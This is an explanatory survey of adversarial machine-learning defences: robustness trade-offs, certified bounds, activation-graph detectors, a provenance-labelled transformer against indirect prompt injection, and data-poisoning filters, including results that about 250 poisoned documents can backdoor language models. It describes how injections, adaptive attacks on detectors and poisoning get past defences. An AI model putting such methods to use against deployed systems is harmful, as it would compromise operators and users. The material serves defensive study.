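An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature against the label, which changes the mean of their average from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*. The average then gives the right label only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so it keeps its sign and is still right 95% of the time. Compared with the average, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 4.9 points less clean accuracy but about 95 points more robust accuracy.

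A cleverer combination of the features doesn't escape the problem. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example have exactly the same distribution as those of a clean −1 example. Only the strong feature still separates the two groups. It equals +1 in 95% of the attacked +1 examples and in 5% of the clean −1 examples, a ratio of 19 to 1. Whatever its rule, a classifier can therefore answer "+1" at most 19 times as often on the attacked +1 examples as on the clean −1 examples, where that answer is an error. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so:

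robust accuracy ≤ 19 × clean error rate

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy here, and one with 99.9% at most 1.9%.

Real images may contain something like these weak features. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites work by Ilyas and colleagues that attributes the conflict to features that help predict the label but are sensitive to small perturbations. Adversarial training penalises the use of these features, even though an ordinary classifier benefits from them.

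Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, finds a related conflict between robustness and accuracy in a network's last layer. This layer usually multiplies the features by learned weights. An alternative layer picks the label whose typical example is nearest in feature space. The alternative reacts less to changes in the features, so it is harder to fool but worse at telling classes apart.

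### Whether the cost is inevitable

The bound from Tsipras and colleagues applies to data in which a permitted change makes one class look statistically like the other. Photographs don't seem to be like that, since a change of 8/255 per colour value doesn't make a truck look like a car to a person. This suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. On this view, the observed loss of accuracy comes from too little data or poor training methods.

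The best support for this view is what happens when the training set grows. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* notes that methods using extra unlabelled images have improved the available combinations of clean and robust accuracy. The effect is visible in results for one network design, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10. The PGD row comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from RobustBench, and all the robust accuracies are AutoAttack results at about 8/255:

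| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% | – |
| PGD, no extra images | 87.49% | 50.96% | 12.5% |
| With extra unlabelled images (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% | 7.9% |
| With 20 million synthetic images (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% | 3.4% |
| With 10 million synthetic images, another method (2023) | 93.69% | 63.89% | 1.7% |

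From the PGD row to the last one, the gap in clean accuracy shrinks from 7.3 points to 1.1, while robust accuracy rises by 13 points. These models also differ in training method, so extra data may not explain all of the improvement. The ordinary model was trained without synthetic images and might have improved with them. The last two rows still show a trade-off, because the model with better clean accuracy is less robust. Much of the accuracy lost in early models was therefore avoidable, but none of these results shows that the loss can reach zero at this budget.

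The last column of the table gives the share of attacked inputs above which the robust model classifies more inputs correctly overall than the ordinary one. If the robust model loses *g* points of clean accuracy and has robust accuracy *r*, and the ordinary model fails on every attacked input, that share is *g*/(*g* + *r*). For the PGD row it is 7.29/(7.29 + 50.96), or 12.5%. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. An operator who is harmed more by letting a malicious file through than by blocking a harmless one would switch to the robust model at a lower share.

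### How large the gap is across published models

Papers on robust models usually compare them with other robust models, so readers can't easily see how much the defence reduced accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended ones. Its baselines from the public leaderboard Papers with Code are the best undefended accuracy, the median, and the best as of the year each robust model was published. For 184 of the models, it also uses an undefended network of the same design, or a similar one in the 94 cases where Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design.

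The table shows the mean gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points. In the second row, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of to each value.

| Data and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
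| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Some of the reference accuracies look wrong. Bunzel calculates the best undefended accuracy with and without models that used extra training data, and the two figures are identical on every dataset. On ImageNet both are 91.0%, which he credits to CoCa, a model that also trained on huge outside collections of images. The gap to the best undefended model therefore partly reflects the benefit of extra data.

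The CIFAR-100 figures contain a clearer mistake. Bunzel puts the top robust model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below a similar undefended network. That implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, the figure he lists for the substitute network on CIFAR-10. His CIFAR-100 reference for WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%, so the true gap is probably closer to 6 points than 20. The CIFAR-10 figure also seems to have inflated the average gap of 17.47 points.

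The exact matches are more dependable, but they cover only 41 of the 98 models in the first row and 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models. Even among these, Bunzel uses 96.0% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench measured 94.78%. Using the RobustBench figure would reduce the gap for models of that design by 1.2 points.

Bunzel also averages the robust models by year and compares them with the best undefended model available at the time:

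| Year | CIFAR-10, mean clean accuracy | Gap | ImageNet, mean clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | −6.43 | – | – |
| 2019 | 86.99% | −12.38 | 62.56% | −24.98 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | −14.94 | 60.25% | −29.95 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | −11.11 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | −12.00 | 72.64% | −18.36 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | −6.34 | 75.88% | −15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | −8.08 | 77.35% | −13.65 |

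The small gap for 2018 is misleading because its reference accuracy is 93.57%, lower than the 96.0% that Bunzel takes from a 2016 paper. From 2020 on, the CIFAR-10 reference stays at 99.50%, so later changes in the gap come entirely from the robust models. These models improved substantially on both datasets, but on ImageNet even the most robust one in the comparison, with 62.12% robust accuracy, has a clean accuracy of 78.80%, 12.20 points below the best undefended model.

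### The leaders and what they cost to run

In spring 2026, a 2024 model led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the original 50,000 training images. Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

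An adversarially trained network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same design, but the leading ones are large. The CIFAR-10 leader is a WideResNet-94-16, where the first number is the depth and the second is the width. Computation per image grows roughly with depth times the square of the width, so this network needs about ten times as much as a WideResNet-28-10.

On CIFAR-100, the top-ranked model in RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, ranked third, combines the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. Its clean accuracy is 83.08%, almost 8 points higher than the leader's, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, less than one point lower. The operator has to run both networks on every input, but this is one of the least compute-intensive ways to recover clean accuracy because it needs no new training.

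In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank only models that generally have usable gradients, behave the same way every time and do not solve an optimisation problem for each input. They argue that other defences often merely obfuscate gradients. Their documentation also shows a drop in accuracy that tests on clean images miss. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three robust models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of image corruption.

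### A 2026 attempt at a better balance

Wang and colleagues claim that their method, RAAT, improves both clean and robust accuracy. They started with images that the model classifies correctly but would misclassify after an attack with only a tenth of the usual budget. Researchers had disagreed on whether training should emphasise these borderline images more or less. Wang and colleagues found that varying the strength of the attack on them during training had almost no effect on the model's final robustness, while a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the model much less robust.

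RAAT therefore uses a weaker attack on borderline images. For a second training goal, it makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it differently, attacks both and blends the results. It trains the model to give the blended image a blend of its predictions for the two versions before the attack. This is meant to make the model's output change gradually as the image changes.

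In Wang and colleagues' strongest comparison, on CIFAR-10, RAAT had 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, against 82.27% and 50.75% for the most robust earlier method. On CIFAR-100, RAAT beat the same method by about half a point on both measures. These gains are real but small compared with those from millions of extra images. Wang and colleagues rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which treats a point of each as equally valuable. By that measure, the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 averaged 66.9% (84.06% clean and 49.82% robust), against 67.2% for RAAT. An operator who sees few attacks might prefer the earlier method for its higher clean accuracy.

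The size of such gains also depends on the attack used to measure them. Gonçalves and colleagues insert a small module into a network to weaken the internal signals that attacks exploit. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, the module raised robust accuracy by 9.5 points under a 20-step PGD attack but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack, from 44.28% to 47.28%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

### Proving that no attack exists

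All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them. Certified defences provide a proof for each input that no change within a stated distance can alter the model's label. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which works with almost any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
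2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label, together with a radius calculated from the votes.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the radius as:

*r* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here *p*₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and *p*₂ is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, so no change to the input with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can alter the label.

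The radius is calculated for a flat boundary between the two labels, the arrangement easiest for an attacker to exploit. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the winning side, the image must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, which is 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. An attacker has to move the image that far to tie the vote. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy and makes the vote less decisive.

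A radius of 0.64 is small when the change is spread over a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by about 0.0115, or 3/255. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, which at the same noise level requires the winning label to get about 99.975% of the votes. An ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius allows an equal change of less than half of one step out of 255 in each.

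The true probabilities are also unknown, so the program has to estimate them cautiously from a limited number of votes. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, this establishes only that *p*₁ is at least 99.3%, at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.23. A radius of 1.74 would take about 27,000 unanimous votes. The runs are independent, so an operator can spread them over many processors, but a mail service could hardly do that many runs for every message.

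Other methods calculate bounds directly. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values that each pixel could take after an attack and calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer. If the lowest possible score for one label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the label cannot change. This takes about one pass through the network, but it uses a lot of memory and requires special training to keep the ranges narrow. Methods based on a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a model's output can change, can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they work with fewer network designs and often give smaller radii.

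Training for certified robustness can severely reduce accuracy. A small CIFAR-10 network trained this way and listed in RobustBench has 44.73% clean accuracy and is provably robust at 8/255 on 32.24% of test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Adversarially trained models without a proof have far higher accuracy, both on clean images and under AutoAttack.

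### What a certificate does and does not guarantee

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate shows only that the label is stable. The label may be wrong, or the input may already have been attacked. Their example is a classifier that assigns the same label to every input with a probability of 0.75. If σ = 0.5 and the remaining votes all go to one other label, this useless classifier would get a certified radius of 0.34 on every input.

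The objection is strongest when the attacker isn't limited to the certified radius. Suppose a system receives a picture, labels it "truck" and calculates a radius of 0.64. If the attacker could have moved the original by at most 0.5, the original is within the certified region and would also have been labelled "truck", so an attack can't have changed the label. If the attacker could have moved it by 2, the original may be outside that region, and the certified label may be wrong.

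Attackers can also choose a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover, such as rotating the image or planting a backdoor. If they can see the radius, they know that smaller changes won't work and can start their search beyond it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other defences.

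They accept the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think that the way researchers present certificates makes false confidence likely. Their criticism is of how people use the proofs, which remain valid. The proofs rule out all attacks within the stated radius, including ones that nobody has invented yet, which no robustness test can do.

Certificates are most informative on a labelled test set, because the tester knows which answers are correct. The share of images that the model classifies correctly with a large enough radius is a lower bound on robust accuracy for that set. With smoothing, this bound has a small chance of being wrong because the number of votes is limited. An operator can calculate the bound before releasing a model and avoid computing a radius for every live input. The deployed model must still take a vote over noisy copies of each input, because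 the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network.

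## Tracking inputs and the model's computation at run time

Adversarial training changes a model before anyone uses it, but operators can also use provenance to defend a model while it is running. They can record how the model's internal units respond to each input and look for unusual patterns, or label each part of an input by its origin and make the model treat untrusted parts differently.

### Recording a model's response as a graph

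A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each unit's output, its *activation*, feeds into the next layer through learned weights. The weights are the same for every input, so when an attacked picture leads the network to a different answer than the original picture did, some of the activations must also differ.

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) stores a model's activations for an input as an inference provenance graph. Each node is a unit that responded to the input, labelled with its activation, and each edge is the weight between two of these units. The idea comes from operating-system security, where investigators trace an intrusion by linking logged events, such as a program opening a file.

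DeepProv compares the graphs of clean and attacked inputs by how often and how strongly each unit responds. It also trains a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, to tell the two groups apart. This network was 99% accurate, but Ben Hmida and colleagues do not report its detection rate for each attack or its false-positive rate. Their main aim was to repair the model, which DeepProv does by switching off units that respond only to attacked inputs and moving the activations of other suspect units towards their usual values on clean inputs.

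DeepProv tests its repairs on image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on two malware classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the repairs raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 3.14% to 63.29% and lowered its clean accuracy from 87.94% to 84.67%. For this network, DeepProv needed a separate detector to decide which inputs to apply the repairs to. Repairs for one attack did not always help against another. On MNIST, repairs based on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 73.84%, while repairs based on Auto-PGD raised it only to 6.19%. Preparing the repairs took between 2 and 1,400 minutes and averaged 400. The operator does this once per model, and generating the attacks takes most of the time.

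### Detection rates and costs

Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of graph for detection in *NeuroTrace*. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 95% clean accuracy, they recorded the average, overall size and sparsity of the activations in each channel, a group of units that detect one pattern across the image. They then trained a graph neural network to estimate the probability that an input had been attacked.

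The researchers used three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD) and three black-box attacks (Square Attack, SPSA and SIT). Square Attack and SPSA rely on queries, while SIT is a transfer attack that alters blocks of the image so that the result works on more models. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of clean images. For the last column, the researchers trained the detector on black-box attacks and tested it on white-box ones, or the reverse.

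| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on all six | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 90.5% | 100% | 96.67% |
| Auto-PGD | 89.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Square Attack | 98.0% | 100% | 96.67% |
| SPSA | 97.0% | 100% | 93.33% |
| SIT | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the most interesting, because a real attacker may use a method that the detector has never seen, but it is also the least certain. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of just 30 attacked and 30 clean images per attack, which would be far too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1%. Such a small sample may also explain why the detector seems to catch FGSM better after training on other attacks than on FGSM itself. The tests in the first column used 200 clean images, so a 1% false-positive rate there means two clean images were flagged.

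Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues also used unusually strong attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Larger changes probably leave clearer traces in the network, so the detector may do worse at the usual budget. On two malware classifiers, the detector separated clean and attacked inputs perfectly, but each test used only one attack, which altered the numbers that represent a program.

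Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues give conflicting figures for the time and storage each CIFAR-10 graph requires. Their description of the method gives 15 to 25 milliseconds and 0.5 to 2 megabytes, while their measurements give 16 to 21 seconds and 5.3 megabytes. Extracting a million graphs one after another would take under six hours at 20 milliseconds each, but about six months at 16 seconds each. At 5.3 megabytes each, they would fill 5.3 terabytes, although an operator could save much of that space by storing the weights only once. The researchers acknowledge that extraction can take tens of seconds, and recommend it for audits and investigations after an incident, where a delay matters less.

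### Attackers who also target the detector

The DeepProv and NeuroTrace papers report no tests against an attacker who also tries to fool the detector. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues call such testing a crucial next step. The omission is serious because Carlini and Wagner broke all ten earlier detectors they tested when their attacks took the detector into account.

Such an attacker searches for an allowed image *z* that solves two problems at once:

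maximise *L*(*z*, *y*) − λ · *D*(*z*)

Here *L* is the classifier's loss on the correct label *y*, *D* is a loss that grows as the detector becomes more confident that *z* is an attack, and λ sets the balance between them. An attacker with full access can usually calculate the gradients of both terms. NeuroTrace leaves out units whose activations fall below a threshold. This step has no useful gradient, but an attacker could try replacing it with a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding.

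Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, ran this kind of attack on a simpler detector that also reads internal activations. Depending on the dataset, 98% to 100% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector rated a randomly chosen attacked image as less suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 97% of the time. This shows that activations can separate ordinary attacks from clean inputs and still be easy to manipulate, though it does not prove that a graph-based detector would fail as badly.

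Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own defence is a second network, the verifier, which they trained on attacks that target both networks. The verifier flags an input if it gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. With a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 39% to 47% of attacks at 8/255 that took it into account. When they limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, it caught 62% on one dataset but under 3% on the other two. They also used records of internal activations to design the training attacks. This improved the verifier's accuracy on clean inputs, but raised the share of attacks that got past it on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 57%. The protection against attacks came from training against attackers who knew about the verifier.

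An operator who retrains or replaces a network also has to update any detector that reads its activations, because the same units may no longer respond to the same things. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reuses the main part of a graph-based detector and trains only the parts that connect it to the new network. Across four attacks that also targeted the detector, this worked better overall than training a new detector from scratch, though not always when training data was very scarce. The operator has to keep running the old network alongside the new one.

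### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that withstands such attackers may produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare in most systems. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks, flags 1% of harmless inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

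Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase this share to only 0.99%. The false-positive rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is that low, a tester would need to run more than 31,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm.

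Laboratory tests often hide the problem because they use equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs. In such a test, the same detector would raise 95 true alarms for every false one.

If the operator blocks every flagged input automatically, the system rejects about 105 harmless inputs for each attack it stops. This could be worthwhile if a missed attack would be extremely harmful and a blocked user could easily try again. It would be a poor choice for a mail service, where someone who receives 100 legitimate messages a day would lose one of them. Using several detectors that can each block an input would add more false positives. A milder response, such as asking the user for confirmation or running a slower check, makes the same error rate easier to tolerate.

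At two minutes per alarm, human reviewers would need about 336 hours to get through the 10,094 alarms, and one in every 106 would be an attack. Reviewers may stop looking carefully long before they reach an attack, and they may also fail to recognise it, since many image attacks are invisible to people.

An alarm still raises the probability of an attack from one in 10,000 to nearly one in 100. The detector is more useful where attacks are more common. If one input in 100 is an attack, 49% of its alarms are real. If investigators of an incident have already narrowed the inputs to a set in which one in ten is an attack, 91% are real. This supports the advice from Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues to use their graphs in investigations.

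### Making a language model use origin labels

Labelling text by its origin avoids alarms because the system doesn't have to decide whether a particular text is an attack. Researchers have developed this approach for language models, which process text in small pieces called tokens. An assistant that summarises a web page receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the page as one sequence of tokens. In an attack known as indirect prompt injection, someone hides a command in the page, and the model may obey it.

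Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, separated instructions from data by rotating the list of numbers that represents each data token. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and change how strongly tokens from different sources can affect each other. Their *provenance-aware transformer* gives every token one of four labels:

- 0 for the operator's instructions.
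- 1 for the model's own output.
- 2 for the user's input and other trusted content.
- 3 for untrusted outside content.

The model adds a learned signal for the label to each token's representation. It also uses the labels in *attention*, the step that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. For current token *i* and earlier token *j*, the attention score is:

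score = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The first part is the ordinary score, which the model calculates from two lists of *d* numbers, *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ. *B* is a learned adjustment that depends only on the labels *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ. It starts strongly negative when the user's or the model's own tokens attend to untrusted ones, and at zero for all other pairs. Suppose two earlier tokens, one of them untrusted, have equal scores, so that each gets half the attention. If *B* subtracts 5 from the untrusted token's score, that token's share falls to 0.7%.

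Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with these additions, first on general tasks and then on 60,200 examples, 24,079 of which contained injected commands. They attacked one of the models, LLaMA-3-8B, using two existing methods with full access to its parameters. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the model follow an injected command, and Neural Exec optimises a trigger text for the same purpose. The success rate is the share of all injection attempts in which the model's output followed the injected command.

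| Version of LLaMA-3-8B | GCG | Neural Exec |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.71% | 48.44% |
| Fine-tuned without origin labels | 3.19% | 19.69% |
| Provenance-aware | 1.44% | 1.56% |

For Neural Exec, their text gives slightly different figures, a fall from 47.81% to 0.87%. The fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the improvement against GCG, while the origin labels make a large difference against Neural Exec. The defence relies heavily on the attention adjustment. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off in the finished model, ordinary injected commands succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset.

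An attacker can't use the gradient to change a token's label, but may not need to. The defence adjusts the attention score by a finite amount, so a text that raises the ordinary score by enough would cancel the adjustment. Neither GCG nor Neural Exec was designed to defeat this defence, so an attack that directly targets the attention scores would be a harder test.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary tasks by having a language model compare the original and modified models' answers to 805 prompts. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. The provenance-aware LLaMA won 48.8% of comparisons. Two other modified models won 49.5% and 60.9%, but Mistral-7B won only 42.7%. LLaMA won 58.1% after the same fine-tuning without origin labels, so the labels may have reduced its quality somewhat. The prompts were general instructions, so the comparison doesn't measure how well a model can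 still use a document labelled untrusted.

### Whether the labels can be right

The defence depends on the application labelling every token correctly and on the attacker being unable to influence the labels. Zhang and colleagues consider these conditions realistic because the application can already distinguish text from the operator, the user and outside sources. But labelling a web page as external doesn't identify which sentence in it is malicious.

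In Zhang and colleagues' training examples, and in the main test set they built the same way, the injected command is labelled untrusted and the text around it is labelled trusted. The labels therefore mark exactly where the attack is, information that would not be available in a real application. For real use, they suggest the simple policy of labelling all outside content as untrusted, but they acknowledge that the model then suppresses legitimate text just as strongly as an attack. An assistant asked to summarise an incoming email would have trouble reading it. If the application marks the email as trusted so that the assistant can read it, the attention adjustment no longer limits any command hidden inside.

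Zhang and colleagues propose either finer categories, such as separate labels for trusted and untrusted documents, or moderate suppression combined with a detector. The first option requires someone to decide which sources to trust, and a trusted source can still pass on malicious text. The second brings back false alarms.

Labels can also get lost as text moves through a system. If a user copies a paragraph from a malicious page into the chat, the application labels it as user input. If the assistant summarises the page and repeats the hidden command, the summary counts as the model's own output. To prevent this, the application would have to attach the untrusted label to everything derived from the page, including saved notes that the assistant reads later.

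## Filtering training data by its source

Operators can also use the source of data earlier, when they choose the examples a model learns from. Most filters for training data use only the content of the examples. Attackers who plan for such filters often get past them, which is the main reason to consider sources as well.

### Removing unusual examples

A common filter removes outliers, on the assumption that poisoned examples look different from clean ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a version for data with two classes that removes any example too far from the average of its own class. They calculated the averages from clean data only, an advantage that no real operator has. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a straight boundary, on the remaining examples.

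The filter worked well on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. No attack raised the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. The filter did much worse on IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews labelled positive or negative. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error there from 12% to 23% by adding 750 poisoned reviews, or 3% of the size of the set. Ones and sevens form two well-separated groups, so an image that passes the filter as a 1 has to resemble a 1 and can do little harm. The averages for positive and negative reviews are close together, and the reviews contain 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative. This gives an attacker many ways to write a harmful review that stays near the average.

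The 4% is only the worst result among the attacks they tried. Steinhardt and colleagues also calculated a limit for every attack that passes the filter. Take any fixed set of parameters θ. Let *A*(θ) be its average loss on the clean training examples, *W*(θ) its loss on the worst example that the filter would accept, and ε the number of poisoned examples per clean one. Then:

average loss of the trained model on clean examples ≤ *A*(θ) + ε · *W*(θ)

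Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on all the examples, clean and poisoned, so the trained model's total can't exceed the total for any other parameters θ. The poisoned examples add at most ε · *W*(θ) to the total for θ. Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean examples and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter accepts. With ε = 0.3, the trained model's total is at most 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09. A support vector machine has a loss of at least 1 on every example it gets wrong, so it would misclassify at most 9% of the clean examples.

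The real limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for a set of dog and fish photographs. These limits are approximate for new data, and they don't hold for neural networks, because training may not find the parameters with the lowest loss.

A real operator has to calculate the averages from data that may be poisoned. With up to 5% poison, the digit classifier remained safe. At 30%, the poisoned images shifted the averages so far that the filter accepted much more harmful examples, and the error rose from 1% to 40%.

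Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five filters that remove unusual training examples. Two use the class averages to find these examples, and the other three remove examples that a first model fits badly, that don't match the main patterns of variation in the data, or that are far from their nearest neighbours. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class, while the attacker could add only 3%, so a perfect filter could have removed all the poison. Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to work whichever filter the operator chose. On 4,137 Enron emails, they raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% with about 124 poisoned messages. On the IMDB dataset, the error rose from 12% to 29%.

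The attacks get past the nearest-neighbour filter by placing many poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours. Clustering also helps against the filter that uses a first model, because that model can greatly reduce its training loss by fitting the whole cluster. Against the filters based on averages, the attacks search for the most harmful examples within the region that the filter accepts. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a two-class support vector machine and a fixed filter of this general kind, an attacker needs only two distinct examples, one per class, repeated as often as necessary. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

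None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, so an operator who tested only against those would have thought the filters safe. Researchers made the same mistake with defences against evasion. However, the attacker in these experiments knows an unusual amount, including the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The poisoned emails are also only word counts, and someone who read them might notice that they don't form sentences.

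### Testing one example at a time

An operator can instead judge an example by its effect on the model. Nelson and colleagues did this with a test they call Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which compares small spam filters trained with and without each message. Each comparison used 20 training messages and 50 validation messages, and they averaged five comparisons per candidate. Every dictionary-attack message made the filter misclassify an average of at least 6.8 legitimate messages that it had previously classified correctly, out of about 25. Ordinary spam messages caused at most 4.4 such errors, so any threshold between the two figures separated attack messages from ordinary spam.

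The training sets have to be tiny for one message to affect the results. In a set of 10,000 messages, a single poisoned message less extreme than an entire dictionary may not change any result, even if a hundred like it would do serious damage. RONI also takes at least one extra training run for every candidate, which is practical with 20 messages and a simple filter but not with a large neural network.

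### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers usually report the percentage, which can be misleading for language models because they train on billions of tokens. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

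The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

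These experiments don't show that 250 web pages can put a backdoor into a finished assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more documents. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with further training on clean text. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the safety training that developers do before release.

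But the results do show why an operator shouldn't set limits as percentages. Suppose no website may supply more than 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens. One site could still contribute 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the poisoned documents contained.

RONI would probably accept such documents too. The fine-tuned models with a backdoor did about as well on standard tests as models without one, so removing the poisoned examples would not noticeably improve results on clean inputs.

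### Testing each source as a group

If an attacker controls a device or an account, many of the examples it supplies may be poisoned. An operator can therefore test them together, which makes their effect much easier to see than testing each one separately, as RONI does. Suppose each of 100 poisoned examples lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. A validation set of 100 examples can't show a change that small, but removing all 100 poisoned examples might raise accuracy by 5 points.

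Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, turned this idea into a filter. The version for operators who have some trusted examples works as follows:

1. Group the untrusted examples by one item in their source records, such as the device, the account or the version of a device's software.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted examples and another with one group left out.
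3. Test both models on the trusted examples.
4. If the model without the group is more accurate, remove the group permanently. Repeat with the next group.

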